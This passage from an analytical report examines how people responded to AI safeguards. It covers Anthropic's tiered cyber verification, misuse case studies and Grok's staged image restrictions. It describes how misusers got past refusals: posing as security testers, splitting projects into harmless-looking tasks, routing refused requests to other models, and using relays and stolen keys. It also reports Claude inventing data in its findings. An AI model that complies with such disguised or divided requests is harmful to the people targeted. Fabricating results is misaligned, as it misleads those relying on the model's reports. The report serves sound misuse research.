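Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) comes closest to providing evidence about many users. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, said that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. But Perla's business benefits when people use several models, and his statement doesn't show that his users actually relied less on Claude.

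Anthropic's figures cover how often its safeguards triggered, but not what people did next. No survey seems to have measured how many defenders applied, waited, fell back or left, so these accounts show only that each response happens. They do suggest that time matters as much as privacy. A company dealing with an ongoing break-in and a programmer with one line to fix both had little use for an approval that would arrive days later.

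### Verified access in three tiers

From April, Anthropic ran two schemes for trusted users. Project Glasswing gave organisations that secure critical software access to Mythos, and the Cyber Verification Program loosened the safeguards on Opus and Sonnet. In August, Anthropic also let enterprise customers run Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, a tool that scans a customer's own code (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*). On 6 October, it merged the two schemes into one with three tiers (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). Members get Mythos, the model behind Fable, with safeguards that depend on their tier.

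Anthropic used Opus 5.5 to test the difference between tiers, with five attempts at each of ten challenges that require planning and carrying out a multistage cyber operation. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports the results, and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the conditions.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who may apply | Target for a decision | Result in 50 trials |
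|---|---|---|---|---|
| No verification | Code review, patching known flaws, sorting security alerts | No application needed | None | All blocked at the first prompt |
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | Two days | 46 blocked at some point, 4 completed |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development | Organisations | Two weeks, currently longer | None blocked, 34 completed |
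| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure | Organisations, reviewed with the US government | None | Not reported |

The model was the same in every trial, so the differences come from the safeguards. The lowest tier of verification spares defenders many interruptions without making the model very effective at attacks. Even full approval has limits. In September, Anthropic reminded an approved applicant that it would still block ransomware development.

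CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that, by Anthropic's count, vetted users in the Glasswing program found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. The figure comes from a survey of some of the Glasswing partners, and it doesn't show how many they would have found with a public model.

OpenAI similarly separates its users. In September 2026, it said only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities of GPT-6 Astra. By November, it had another model for this purpose, GPT-6 Cyber, according to a headline in Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*.

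### Posing as a defender

As of early December 2026, there seems to be no public case of anyone obtaining verified cyber access from Anthropic by deception. This is weak evidence that it never happened, since a successful impostor would stay silent and Anthropic could remove one without announcing it. In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton remarks in passing that access to Mythos has not always stayed with the selected companies.

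Helton compares verification to the checks banks use to tie each account to a real person and watch for unusual activity. Individual applicants need a physical identity document and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic rejects photocopies, screenshots and digital identity cards. From organisations, it usually won't accept a LinkedIn profile as evidence of security work.

How much an impostor could gain depends on the access tier. Defense Access is the easiest to get, but it allowed only four of the 50 simulated operations to succeed. Red Team Access would be more useful to an impostor, but a newly invented testing firm would not qualify, because a small firm without professional accreditation needs a registration at least a year old, two certified testers and documents from recent work.

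Many of the conditions instead guard against someone stealing or borrowing a real defender's approved account, which would give them access without having to invent credentials. Members must replace their access keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December even the lowest tier requires phishing-resistant login. Anthropic also caps approved users at 75 for Red Team Access and 25 for Specialized Access.

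### From Fable 5 to Fable 5.2

Anthropic reduced the number of cyber blocks twice before the end of the year. When it released Fable 5.1 in September, it said that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cyber interventions per session. Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November, and Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that cyber blocks fell by about another 60% in early testing. If both figures measured the same thing for the same users, those users would now see about a sixth as many blocks as on Fable 5. The figures may not be comparable in this way, and the new classifier in July had increased the number of blocks before the first reduction.

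It's less clear that Anthropic narrowed the safety margin. The company says that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as Fable 5.1's. Raising the blocking threshold alone would let more harmful requests through, so if the claim is right, the classifier must have become better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones. A drop in blocks wouldn't confirm this, because blocks would also fall if security workers had learned to take their cyber questions elsewhere.

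The main categories hardly changed, and Fable 5.2 still blocks penetration testing and exploit generation. Harmless requests also continued to trigger the restrictions. TecnoAndroid's *Claude Mythos 5.2 scova più bug* describes how Fable 5.1 handed off a simple request to log in to a cloud server, even though Fable had set up the account itself. Le Goff, in *Claude Fable 5.2 réduit les faux positifs de 55 %*, cites an independent test in which Fable 5.2 handed off a request for a plan to make an application more secure. He also points out that users cannot work out how likely their next request is to get through from an average 55% fall in blocks across all subjects.

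Blocked biology requests now go to the newer Opus 5, but blocked cyber requests still go to Opus 4.8, as they did in June. Fable has improved since then, so each remaining cyber block probably lowers the quality of the answer more than it used to.

There is no comparable series of figures for misuse. Anthropic's *Security* page lists a report of 10 September on malicious operations that the company had disrupted over the previous eight months. That period began long before Fable 5 existed and ended about two months after Anthropic published its four classes. Case studies from that period can show what misusers tried, but not whether they tried more often or more skilfully once they could read the list. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) mentions an August case in which hackers attacked seven companies using Cursor's coding agent, after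 persuading it that the intrusion was simulated. Nothing connects this deception to Anthropic's list, and people were disguising requests to AI models long before the list appeared.

Judging whether publication helped misusers would require data on how often they attempted each class of task, and how often they succeeded, before and after July. Only Anthropic has such data for Fable 5. Even Anthropic would struggle to separate the effect of the published list from that of the stricter classifier, because the two arrived at nearly the same time.

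Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, reports that on 24 November Anthropic had a new monitoring system in public beta for business customers whose conversations it does not keep. The system flags misuse spread across many requests, which classifiers can miss, while the data stay in the customer's own cloud.

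## What misusers did after refusals and bans

Some of Anthropic's case studies of malicious operations describe what people did after Claude refused a request or Anthropic closed an account. The newest collection, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, whose aims included election manipulation and guided rockets. Apart from one distillation case, the people behind them used the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not the more heavily restricted Fable or the Mythos models.

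### A cover story from the start

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying campaign against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group wanted Claude Code to break into the targets' networks, and Claude's training should have made it refuse.

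According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the attackers had prepared for refusals. They claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and told Claude it was helping with defensive tests. Their software also split each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate in isolation, and passed them to separate instances of Claude without revealing the wider purpose.

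The deception lasted long enough for the group to launch its campaign. Claude carried out an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work, and a handful of intrusions succeeded. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented data, so the operators had to check its results. The sustained activity eventually led Anthropic to detect the campaign, and over the next ten days it banned accounts as it identified them. Anthropic's report does not cover whether the group came back.

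Anthropic does not mention a specific refusal that led to the cover story, but the operators presumably expected one because they were asking a commercial AI model to hack a government agency. Keeping the exact limits secret would not have stopped them from lying, since all they needed to know was that Claude helps security testers. Making it harder to pose as security testers might have done more, but Anthropic's programme for verifying security professionals did not start until the following year.

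### Asking again

A refusal blocks only one request, and the user can immediately send another. Anthropic describes an account linked to a Chinese police academy student who asked Claude for a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the party-state's term for suppressing unrest and dissent. Claude refused, but after further prompting it produced guidance that named ten private citizens and proposed ways to control them, such as intercepting their petitions or watching their communications. Anthropic doesn't describe the later prompts, which may have disguised the request or simply repeated it.

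A technology company in Istanbul used Claude to build a platform for manipulating elections in Malaysia, with about a thousand fake social media accounts. Claude identified one document as material for political defamation and refused to continue. The operator negotiated milder wording and kept building towards the same capability. Anthropic later removed the operator's account and found no evidence that the campaign had reached real communities.

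The operator of a Russian influence campaign in the Central African Republic wanted Claude to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the operator switched to claims from anonymous sources. Anthropic does not say whether the new version still identified anyone, so it is unclear whether the refusal prevented the worst of the harm or only changed its form.

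One AI developer, which Anthropic does not name, wanted Claude's internal reasoning as training material for its own model. It tested over 12,000 requests, each using a different technique, and Claude's safeguards rejected the vast majority. The developer then ran a larger campaign using the few techniques that had worked.

Visible refusals make this kind of probing easier. Anthropic charges for some blocked requests, which should make such tests expensive, but the account networks behind distillation often use stolen cards or stolen access keys, so someone else pays.

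### Dividing the work

An Iranian developer of spying tools started with openly malicious requests, and Claude refused nine out of ten of them. The developer then split the projects into web-development tasks that each looked harmless, and spread them over later, smaller sessions. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards performed less consistently in those sessions. The results included fake login pages and a Windows program that recorded keystrokes and screenshots. Anthropic found that the developer had used Claude to build and test these tools, not to run attacks, and banned the accounts.

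A group in northern Yemen had many of its requests for help with missile guidance software blocked. It hid the software's purpose and also divided the work so that no single session revealed the whole project. The group later test-fired a guided rocket. The test apparently failed, and within hours the group asked Claude why.

Dividing the work exploits the classifier weakness that the Frontier Model Forum pointed out. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) illustrates the problem with GTG-1002. The paper uses a standard catalogue of attack techniques and a risk score from 0 to 100 to compare 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. GTG-1002 received the maximum score, but it had used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk users. It differed from them by using software that chained the techniques together with little human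 help. Anthropic is now developing ways to detect such chains.

The method also requires the misuser to know how to break the project into parts and put the answers back together. GTG-1002 built a software framework for this, and the weapons developers already had expertise in the hardware they were programming. A novice who needs the model to explain the whole project would presumably find it harder to hide that project from the model. If so, the method is easiest for people who need the model least, though it can still save them considerable time.

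### Moving to a model that answers

In May 2026 Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would have altered the chikungunya virus in ways that affect its transmissibility and ability to evade the immune system. Such work can support vaccine development, but it can also make a virus more dangerous. The classifier blocked every exchange about the application, but Anthropic investigated further, partly because the applicants planned to do the work at a military institute.

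The investigators connected the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. Its developers knew that Claude's refusals bothered these customers, and had built a mechanism that sent requests to a competitor's model when Claude would refuse them.

Anthropic banned all the associated accounts that month. The operator regained access within days, and within weeks was using consumer subscriptions under new identities to develop the platform. The platform began sending biology questions to more permissive models, and the operator wrote a test that failed if a forbidden question reached Claude. Claude wrote much of the code, which the operator had described as a fix for excessive refusals. The chikungunya research also advanced, and Claude helped edit its results, which emphasised the functions the altered virus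 had lost.

This fallback was like Anthropic's own, except that it was meant to give people a fuller answer instead of a weaker one. The operator's customers did not need to know where Claude's restrictions began, because the operator had already learned this.

A silent restriction might have delayed this, since refusals showed the operator which questions to send elsewhere. But virologists would probably have noticed poor advice about viruses, and after enough complaints the operator could have sent all biology questions elsewhere without learning exactly which ones were restricted.

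Another scientist ended up using only Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which belong to Anthropic's weakest class of models. The researcher was planning experiments on how highly pathogenic bird flu adapts to mammals, and exchanged thousands of messages with the two models over several weeks. Anthropic attributes the use of weaker models to its classifiers, which robustly block such work on stronger ones, and estimates that the researcher got limited, mostly clerical help.

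If Anthropic is right, the restriction worked even though the researcher did not give up, because the researcher moved to a weaker model, gained less capability from it, and remained visible to Anthropic. However, Anthropic is assessing its own safeguard and describes no blocked request on a stronger model, so the researcher may have had other reasons to choose the older models. The company also does not claim that any of the scientists in its biology cases intended harm, so they count as misusers only in the sense that they wanted help Anthropic forbids.

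### From refusal to ban

General descriptions of escalating enforcement, such as Clifford's, start with a warning or a temporary limit. Anthropic mentions neither in these case studies. It blocks some requests, investigates if the pattern looks serious, and then bans every account it can link to the same people. It then builds detectors for their habits and often passes information to other AI developers or the authorities. In cases like these, a warning would prompt the misuser to hide better, which may be why Anthropic doesn't give one.

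Banning a group's accounts in stages can warn the group that it is being investigated. Anthropic closed GTG-1002's accounts one after another while it was still mapping the operation. This stopped some of the harm early, but it could also have alerted the group. Waiting until investigators have found every account avoids that problem but lets the attack continue.

Anthropic sometimes finds it easier to enforce a rule unrelated to the suspected misuse. Two researchers had used Claude for work on toxins that could lead to painkillers or to incapacitating agents, and the biology classifier blocked little of it. Anthropic banned both for using Claude from unsupported regions, so it did not have to decide what they intended.

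Misusers with spare accounts can return almost immediately after a ban. Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign it has measured, with over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. The campaign relied on two main pools of fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic banned the first, which had nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly shifted to the second. The attribution to Alibaba, a competitor, is Anthropic's own.

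Some misusers use several accounts from the start. The maker of a fake-news programme in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts to avoid usage limits and detection. Anthropic banned the accounts and said it expected further attempts.

People banned by one company may also move to another company's model. OpenAI told Anthropic about suspected repeat offenders on OpenAI's platform, and the tip led Anthropic to someone who was using Claude to produce political posts in Kenya that looked like spontaneous public opinion. Anthropic does not say whether this person had switched to Claude after an OpenAI ban or had been using both services. Anthropic might have missed this activity if it had looked only at its own users.

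Outside its part on distillation, the September report contains 36 case studies, and only the one about the virology platform describes a return to Claude after a ban. Most of the others end with the ban. Those people may have given up, come back unnoticed, or moved to another model. Returns that Anthropic notices can help it learn more about the misuse, as happened when the virology platform's operator came back.

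A ban can also come too late, because the developer cannot withdraw software that the model has already helped build. A consultant in Mali used Claude to design a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service, covering roughly 25 million SIM cards. By the time Anthropic banned the account, the service was running the platform on its own computers with a local AI model, so the ban stopped only the design work. The group in Yemen had likewise built a simulation toolkit that works without Claude.

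### Buying and stealing access

Some people pay a reseller for access instead of opening their own accounts. Anthropic traced a grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, to a relay service with more than a dozen unrelated customers. Some of the service's logins came from proxy servers that a banned network of accounts had also used. One customer got Opus 5 to draft the whole application in about an hour. The classifier did not block it because the work explicitly aimed to weaken the virus, so the customer had no refusal to overcome and was using the relay to get access to Claude.

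Banning a shared relay affects all its customers at once, but the relay makes it harder to tell what each customer wants. Using a relay is risky for customers too. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group advertised cheap access to Claude, secretly sent the requests to a different model, and stole its customers' login details to sell to other resellers.

Other misusers steal access keys, the codes that let a customer's software use Claude. Anthropic says a stolen key gives the thief free computing power and makes the activity look like the victim's. A French-speaking hacker who attacked European political parties ran his campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys and mixed his requests with the owners' normal traffic. Warnings and bans have little effect on such thieves, because the warning goes to the victim and the ban interrupts the victim's business while the thief switches to another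 key.

A stolen key gives access only to the models its owner can use. A Russian-speaking criminal who wanted an unreleased Claude model stole keys from an AI company and then attacked about thirty others in roughly four days. He tried more than a dozen routes to the model, and all failed. Anthropic also reports that other groups have tried to reach restricted models through its trusted access programmes and through outside evaluators. Restricting a capability to a few users does not stop people from trying to reach it, but it reduces the number of accounts that would give a thief access.

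### How often each response appears

Nine of the 36 case studies mention a refusal or a block. The table counts the responses in those nine and in GTG-1002, which prepared its cover story in advance. An operation can appear in several rows.

| Response | Operations | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Gave up altogether | 0 | None |
| Claimed a legitimate purpose or hid the real one | 5 | GTG-1002, Malaysia, Central African Republic, Yemen, virology platform |
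| Divided the work into harmless-looking parts | 3 | GTG-1002, Iranian spying tools, Yemen |
| Used another model | 2 | Virology platform, bird flu |
| Returned under new accounts after a ban | 1 | Virology platform |
| Used resellers | 1 | Virology platform |
| Tried again in a way Anthropic does not describe | 1 | Police academy student |
| No later response described | 2 | Recruitment of Uyghurs in Syria, two Iranian surveillance units |

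Ten operations are too few to rank the responses by frequency, and all ten involve a single company's models. Some rows also depend on judgement calls, such as counting softened wording as hiding a request's purpose. Anthropic writes that all four weapons-development groups it reports on divided their work, but it describes blocks for only one, so the table leaves out the other three. It also leaves out the resellers and key thieves who met no reported refusal.

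In at least six of the ten operations, Anthropic describes people who changed their approach after a refusal or a block, and most of them then got at least part of what they wanted. These cases are better evidence about visible refusals than about advance announcements of restrictions, since none involved an announcement. Nobody hurried to use Claude before a restriction took effect, which is the response most closely tied to such announcements.

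The set of 832 banned accounts is much larger, but it contains almost no information about how users responded to enforcement. Guru and colleagues do not report how many of the users had met refusals or how many came back after their bans. They also treat each account as one actor, so someone who opened a new account after every ban would appear in the data as several people.

The researchers found "defense evasion", which here means hiding from security software on other people's computers, among 84.4% of the actors. This figure does not measure attempts to get past Claude's safeguards. They also report that the share of actors with at least a medium risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the year they studied to 56% in the second. Misusers may have become bolder, but the models also improved during that year, and the researchers acknowledge that better detection may have contributed.

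According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), these 832 accounts were a subset of those Anthropic banned in that period. Anthropic selected them because it knew enough about their activities to analyse them in detail. Someone who made two attempts and left would rarely have produced enough material to be included.

### The trade in jailbreaks

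Misusers can learn jailbreaks from others instead of discovering their own. Ryan Aliapoulios of Open Measures, a company that tracks threats across online platforms, studied where people exchange them. In IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares*, he says that jailbreaking was once a niche interest but now has a division of labour, with people discovering techniques on 4chan, developing them together on Discord and selling them on Telegram. He adds that posts on X advertise the techniques and direct readers to the other platforms, but calls this observation more subjective than the rest.

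The article does not report prices, the number of buyers, how often the techniques on sale work, or how long they last. Many participants may not be misusers, since breaking an AI company's rules can be legal and harmless, and some people do it as a hobby. The research therefore shows that people share jailbreaks, but not how much misuse results.

Misusers also share what they learn inside organisations. Anthropic found that a Chinese state security bureau had written a manual on using AI for surveillance, with a prompt instructing Claude to act as a state intelligence analyst. Someone in an influence operation was preparing a course to teach others the workflow. Anyone can now download automated attack software similar to GTG-1002's.

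Sharing workarounds weakens the case for keeping restrictions secret. A hidden restriction may stop most individual misusers, but it protects little once one skilled person finds a way around it and publishes the method. Sharing also makes a method easier for developers to find and fix, because they can read public forums and buy what is for sale. The forums may therefore contain mainly techniques that developers already know about or will soon fix.

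### People who gave up

The zero in the first row of the table is the least informative number in it. If Claude refuses 1,000 people who want help with fraud, 900 might give up, 80 might try again without success, and 20 might find a way through and attract an investigation. A report on those 20 would make it look as if everyone persisted. Threat reports also leave out people who disguise their purpose well enough to avoid investigation.

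Anthropic has become more cautious about what its cases represent. *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) presented four operations that illustrated emerging trends and called them representative of broader patterns. All four case descriptions end with a ban. By September 2026, Anthropic was saying that its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones it had found.

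The word "adapted" can also mislead. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (August 2025), which has the same title as the later report, stated that misusers had adapted their operations to exploit AI's most advanced capabilities. This is adaptation to what models can do, which would happen even without restrictions, so it is little evidence of how people respond to restrictions.

Anthropic also has an interest in the conclusions. It uses its biology cases to argue that classifiers alone cannot separate good uses from bad ones, and that developers should offer the most advanced biological capabilities only through trusted access programmes. The cases support this, since the two toxin researchers met hardly any resistance. But a company that chooses its own examples will almost inevitably choose ones that fit its policy, and outsiders cannot inspect the cases Anthropic left out.

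Conversation logs include people who gave up after a refusal. Threat reports miss these people, and nobody in the table's ten operations is known to have given up. Kireyev's study included users whether or not they continued, and in some groups refusals made them less likely to continue. However, most people in such logs are not misusers, and the logs cannot show whether someone returned under a new name.

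An AI developer could combine the two kinds of evidence. It could take every account that a classifier blocked for, say, asking for ransomware, and report how many never sent another such request, how many tried again and how many it later linked to new accounts. The figures would still overstate how many people gave up, because some of those who stopped would have gone to a competitor.

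## Grok's image restrictions, tightened in steps

In January 2026, Elon Musk's companies xAI and X restricted image generation by xAI's chatbot Grok after users had made sexualised images of real people on a very large scale. The companies tightened the restriction in stages while people were using the model, which doesn't happen in any of Anthropic's case studies. They seem to have given no notice before any of the steps, unlike Character.AI and OpenAI, which gave notice periods in other cases.

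### One chatbot, three products

The Privacy Commissioner of Canada's investigation report, *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), describes three ways to use Grok. The @Grok account replies to users in threads on the social network X, and its images there are public by default. "Grok on X" is a chatbot built into the network, and standalone Grok is a separate app and website. Images made with either of these stay private unless the user shares a link.

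On 23 and 24 December 2025, xAI added an edit button to images on X, including images that other people had posted. The button took users to standalone Grok. X and xAI told the commissioner that "adversarial users" then began using innocent-sounding wording to get sexualised images past the existing safeguards. The companies say they started investigating on 28 December. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that by 3 January the Grok account had posted that "lapses in safeguards" had been found and that fixes were urgent.

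### The limit to paying users

xAI told the commissioner that it introduced the first technical restrictions on Thursday 8 January, when it stopped users without a paid X subscription from making images through @Grok. The press dates this step to Friday 9 January. According to Nolan (2026), Grok announced that day that image generation and editing were "currently limited to paying subscribers".

The announcement overstated the change. Ars Technica's *X’s half-assed attempt to paywall Grok doesn’t block free image editing* confirmed that non-paying users could still edit images on X, out of public view. Arab News' *Musk’s AI bot Grok limits image generation on X to paid users* (2026) reported the same day that standalone Grok still made images without a subscription. 404 Media's *Masterful Gambit* describes users who paid $8 a month and could still publicly ask @Grok to undress women in other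 people's posts.

That last report is hard to reconcile with xAI's statement to the commissioner that on 8 January it had also stopped @Grok from making sexualised deepfakes (realistic AI-made or AI-altered images) of identifiable people for any user. X did not announce such a block until six days later. Perhaps the first version was too weak for users to notice, or reached them slowly.

A paywall can discourage misuse even if paying users keep access to the full tool, because a payment makes an account easier to trace. xAI had made a similar argument in an earlier privacy assessment, saying it limited use without a login partly so that misuse would come from accounts it could ban. 404 Media thought Musk was trying to make money from the abuse.

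### The block on edits and the blocks by country

On 14 January, X's safety team announced that it had prevented the Grok account from editing images of real people into "revealing clothing such as bikinis". Channels TV's *Musk's Grok barred from undressing images after global backlash* (2026) quotes the team as saying that this applied to everyone, including subscribers. X also announced a geoblock to stop users from generating images of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing, but only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal".

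News reports disagreed about where X's restrictions applied. The Associated Press' *X says Grok, Musk's AI chatbot, is blocked from undressing images* (2026) reported that the block on edits applied only where such images are illegal. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reported a ban on edits in every country and a ban on generating new images in some. X's wording supports the second reading.

The announcement also left out the standalone Grok app. Its sentence about the geoblock, which Gujarat Samachar's *Elon Musk’s X to stop Grok AI from undressing images after backlash* (2026) quotes in full, mentions only the Grok account and Grok in X. xAI later told the commissioner that on 14 January it had extended its block on sexualised deepfakes to all three products.

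On 15 January, The Washington Times (2026) noted multiple reports that the block on edits was not yet working, and TechSpot (2026) mentioned reports that it was easy to bypass. A week later, standalone Grok was reportedly still producing images of real people undressed, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) reports the most systematic test. Nine reporters gave Grok photos of themselves and asked for changes, often warning that the person in the picture had not consented or was vulnerable. Android Headlines' *Grok AI produces sexualized images in recent tests despite new restrictions* dates the first round to mid-January. Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts in that round and 29 of 43 in a second, according to Particle.news' *New Tests Find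 Musk’s Grok Still Generates Non‑Consensual Sexualized Images*. Systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused comparable requests.

The public @Grok account had improved more than the private chatbot. Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* notes that the account was no longer producing "the same flood". But the block was inconsistent. The Indian outlet MediaNama, cited by Particle.news, found that @Grok still undressed women in images for some paying accounts but not for others.

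Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia on 11 January, before X announced its new measures. After the announcement, Malaysia restored access on 23 January and Indonesia on 1 February.

xAI tightened the standalone app last. By the time of the commissioner's report in June, it had closed the app's main image tool to people who did not pay and limited how much they could generate in its chat. It apparently closed the tool in March, which would mean that free users of standalone Grok kept it for about ten weeks after free users of @Grok lost theirs.

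### Counting the images

Several groups estimated how many sexualised images Grok made, mostly before the restrictions.

| Who counted | Period | What they examined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics, a nonprofit | 25 December to 1 January | Over 20,000 images from posts on X | 53% showed people in "minimal attire" |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group | 29 December to 8 or 9 January | A random 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok posted on X | 65% were sexualised, or about 3.0 million |
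| The New York Times | Nine days from 29 December | Images Grok posted on X | At least 1.8 million sexualised images of women |
| AI Forensics | 13 and 14 January | A later sample | Close to 10% showed people in minimal attire |
| X | Reported in March | Its own records | "Unwanted sexual content violations" down by about half |

AI Forensics used an AI model to classify the images, according to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*, and the Center also used AI in its analysis. The Center counted 12,995 sexualized images in a sample of 20,000, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, and that sample is large enough to make the percentage precise. But Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* points out that the Center did not look at the prompts or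 the original photos and could not determine consent. The Center's estimate of three million may therefore include pictures that people wanted of themselves, or pictures of people who do not exist.

The fall from 53% to about 10% is the clearest sign that something worked. The block on edits could not have had much effect on it, because AI Forensics took its second sample on the day of the announcement and the day before. The paywall and the unannounced block that xAI dates to 8 January are more likely causes. X was also removing images and suspending accounts, the public was angry, and the novelty may have been wearing off. Two samples are too few to separate these causes.

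Percentages can also mislead when the total changes. There seems to be no published total for the days after the paywall, so take two invented totals: 100,000 @Grok images a day before it and 50,000 after. The number showing people in minimal attire would have fallen from 53,000 to 5,000, a steeper drop than the percentages suggest. But the public count would be the same even if the private products were now producing 30,000 of the missing images.

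Only X's figure covers a longer period, and it is the hardest to interpret. The commissioner objected that X had not disclosed the total that was cut in half.

### Did users move to the private products?

The edit button on X had been sending people to standalone Grok since December, so a user who encountered the paywall in a public thread may already have known how to reach the standalone version.

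It is unknown whether many did. Every large count covers images on X, and MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026) describes the Center's sample as publicly posted images. xAI told the commissioner that it had no reliable method for counting harmful deepfakes made with standalone Grok, and it gave no figures on how well its measures worked there.

*Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (Desmarais, 2026) reports a separate analysis, which found that an overwhelming majority of user-generated Grok content from mid-January showed nudity or sexual activity. Much of this material could have come from people who had been using Grok's "spicy mode" for adult content since xAI introduced it the previous summer, rather than from users displaced by the restrictions. Nudity alone also doesn't show that a picture depicts a real person.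 Showing displacement would require a count from before 8 January, made on the same product and in the same way.

There is even less evidence about whether users moved to other services. Reuters got refusals from OpenAI, Google and Meta, which suggests that Grok's largest rivals were poor substitutes, but specialised services for making such images already existed. Some users apparently stayed with Grok and tried to get around its safeguards. The bibliography of *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a study of the technologies behind such images, lists a January article by 404 Media about a Telegram channel that was jailbreaking Grok "Over and Over Again".

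### What the companies and the regulators concluded

X and xAI blamed determined users, telling the commissioner that users bear "primary responsibility" for what they generate. X also argued that the December episode showed that its incident response protocol worked.

The commissioner concluded on 11 June that both companies had broken Canada's privacy law. xAI had rated the periodic generation of sexualised deepfakes as a "low" risk, given its existing safeguards, and had not considered that a large number of users might generate them. The companies noticed the problem on 28 December and took more than ten days to introduce technical measures. The commissioner called the complaint well-founded and unresolved, because the companies had not demonstrated that their newer safeguards worked. The companies disagreed with the findings but agreed to annual independent audits.

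Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened a case against X on 12 January, described in its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026). Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok* (2026) records that Ofcom planned to use its own accounts to test X and Grok on X in February and March. By mid-October, Ofcom had narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content and had not reached a finding.

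The Online Safety Act, which Ofcom enforces, leaves a gap much like the one in X's announcement. Ofcom (2026) said in February that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by standalone Grok, because the Act generally does not cover images that a chatbot makes for one person without searching the internet. The same day, the UK's data protection regulator opened its own investigation, which includes xAI. On 6 February, creating or requesting intimate images of people without their consent became a crime in the UK.

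On 26 January 2026, the European Commission announced that it would examine whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its network (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

### Too gradual or too incomplete?

Each step xAI took was incomplete, and an incomplete restriction can fail even if it is imposed all at once. Acting gradually, with users adapting between the steps, therefore may not be why xAI failed.

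Suppose a museum tries to keep out large bags by posting a guard at the front entrance one week and another at the side entrance the next, but never guards the back. Visitors with bags soon come in through the back. They would have done so even if both guards had started on the same day, so the delay did not cause the problem. The delay would matter if visitors had used the extra week to learn to hide bags under their coats, because they could then get past a guard at any entrance.

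Most of the evidence from January suggests that people got past Grok's restrictions through existing gaps rather than learned workarounds. Journalists found gaps in the paywall on the day they first reported it, when users had had little time to learn how to get around it. As far as anyone knows, the Reuters reporters were not experienced at misusing AI models, and many of their prompts contained an explicit warning that should have made Grok more likely to refuse. Grok complied with 82% of the prompts in the first round and 67% in the second. With so few prompts, the drop could easily be chance, but it gives no sign that the restrictions were becoming easier to defeat.

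Users also adapted. The companies say some users disguised their requests, and people in the Telegram channel seem to have kept finding new ways around the limits. But the companies date the disguises to the days after the edit button appeared in December, before the January steps began. Those users learned by trying requests against existing safeguards, and they could have done the same with a single new restriction.

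xAI could investigate this further with its own records. It could take accounts opened after 14 January, whose owners had probably never practised on the weaker restrictions, and compare their success with that of older accounts. If gradual tightening had trained people, the older accounts should do better on the same product. This comparison would need care, since people who stay through several restrictions may simply be more determined. The wording of successful requests would also help. Plain requests that succeed point to gaps in the restriction, and requests that become more elaborate from one step to the next point to learning.

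The speed of recovery could also help distinguish the two explanations. If the steps were incomplete, the images that each one left possible should keep appearing from the first day. If users learn, successful requests should drop after each step and then climb again. But users can also learn to get around a sudden restriction, so the gradual approach would be to blame only if recovery became faster with each step.

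The geoblock allows a different comparison, between countries. From 14 January, users in some countries could no longer edit existing photos or generate new images, while users elsewhere lost only editing. If abuse continued mainly where generation was still allowed, the likelier reason would be that users there could still generate images, rather than the earlier steps, which were the same everywhere.

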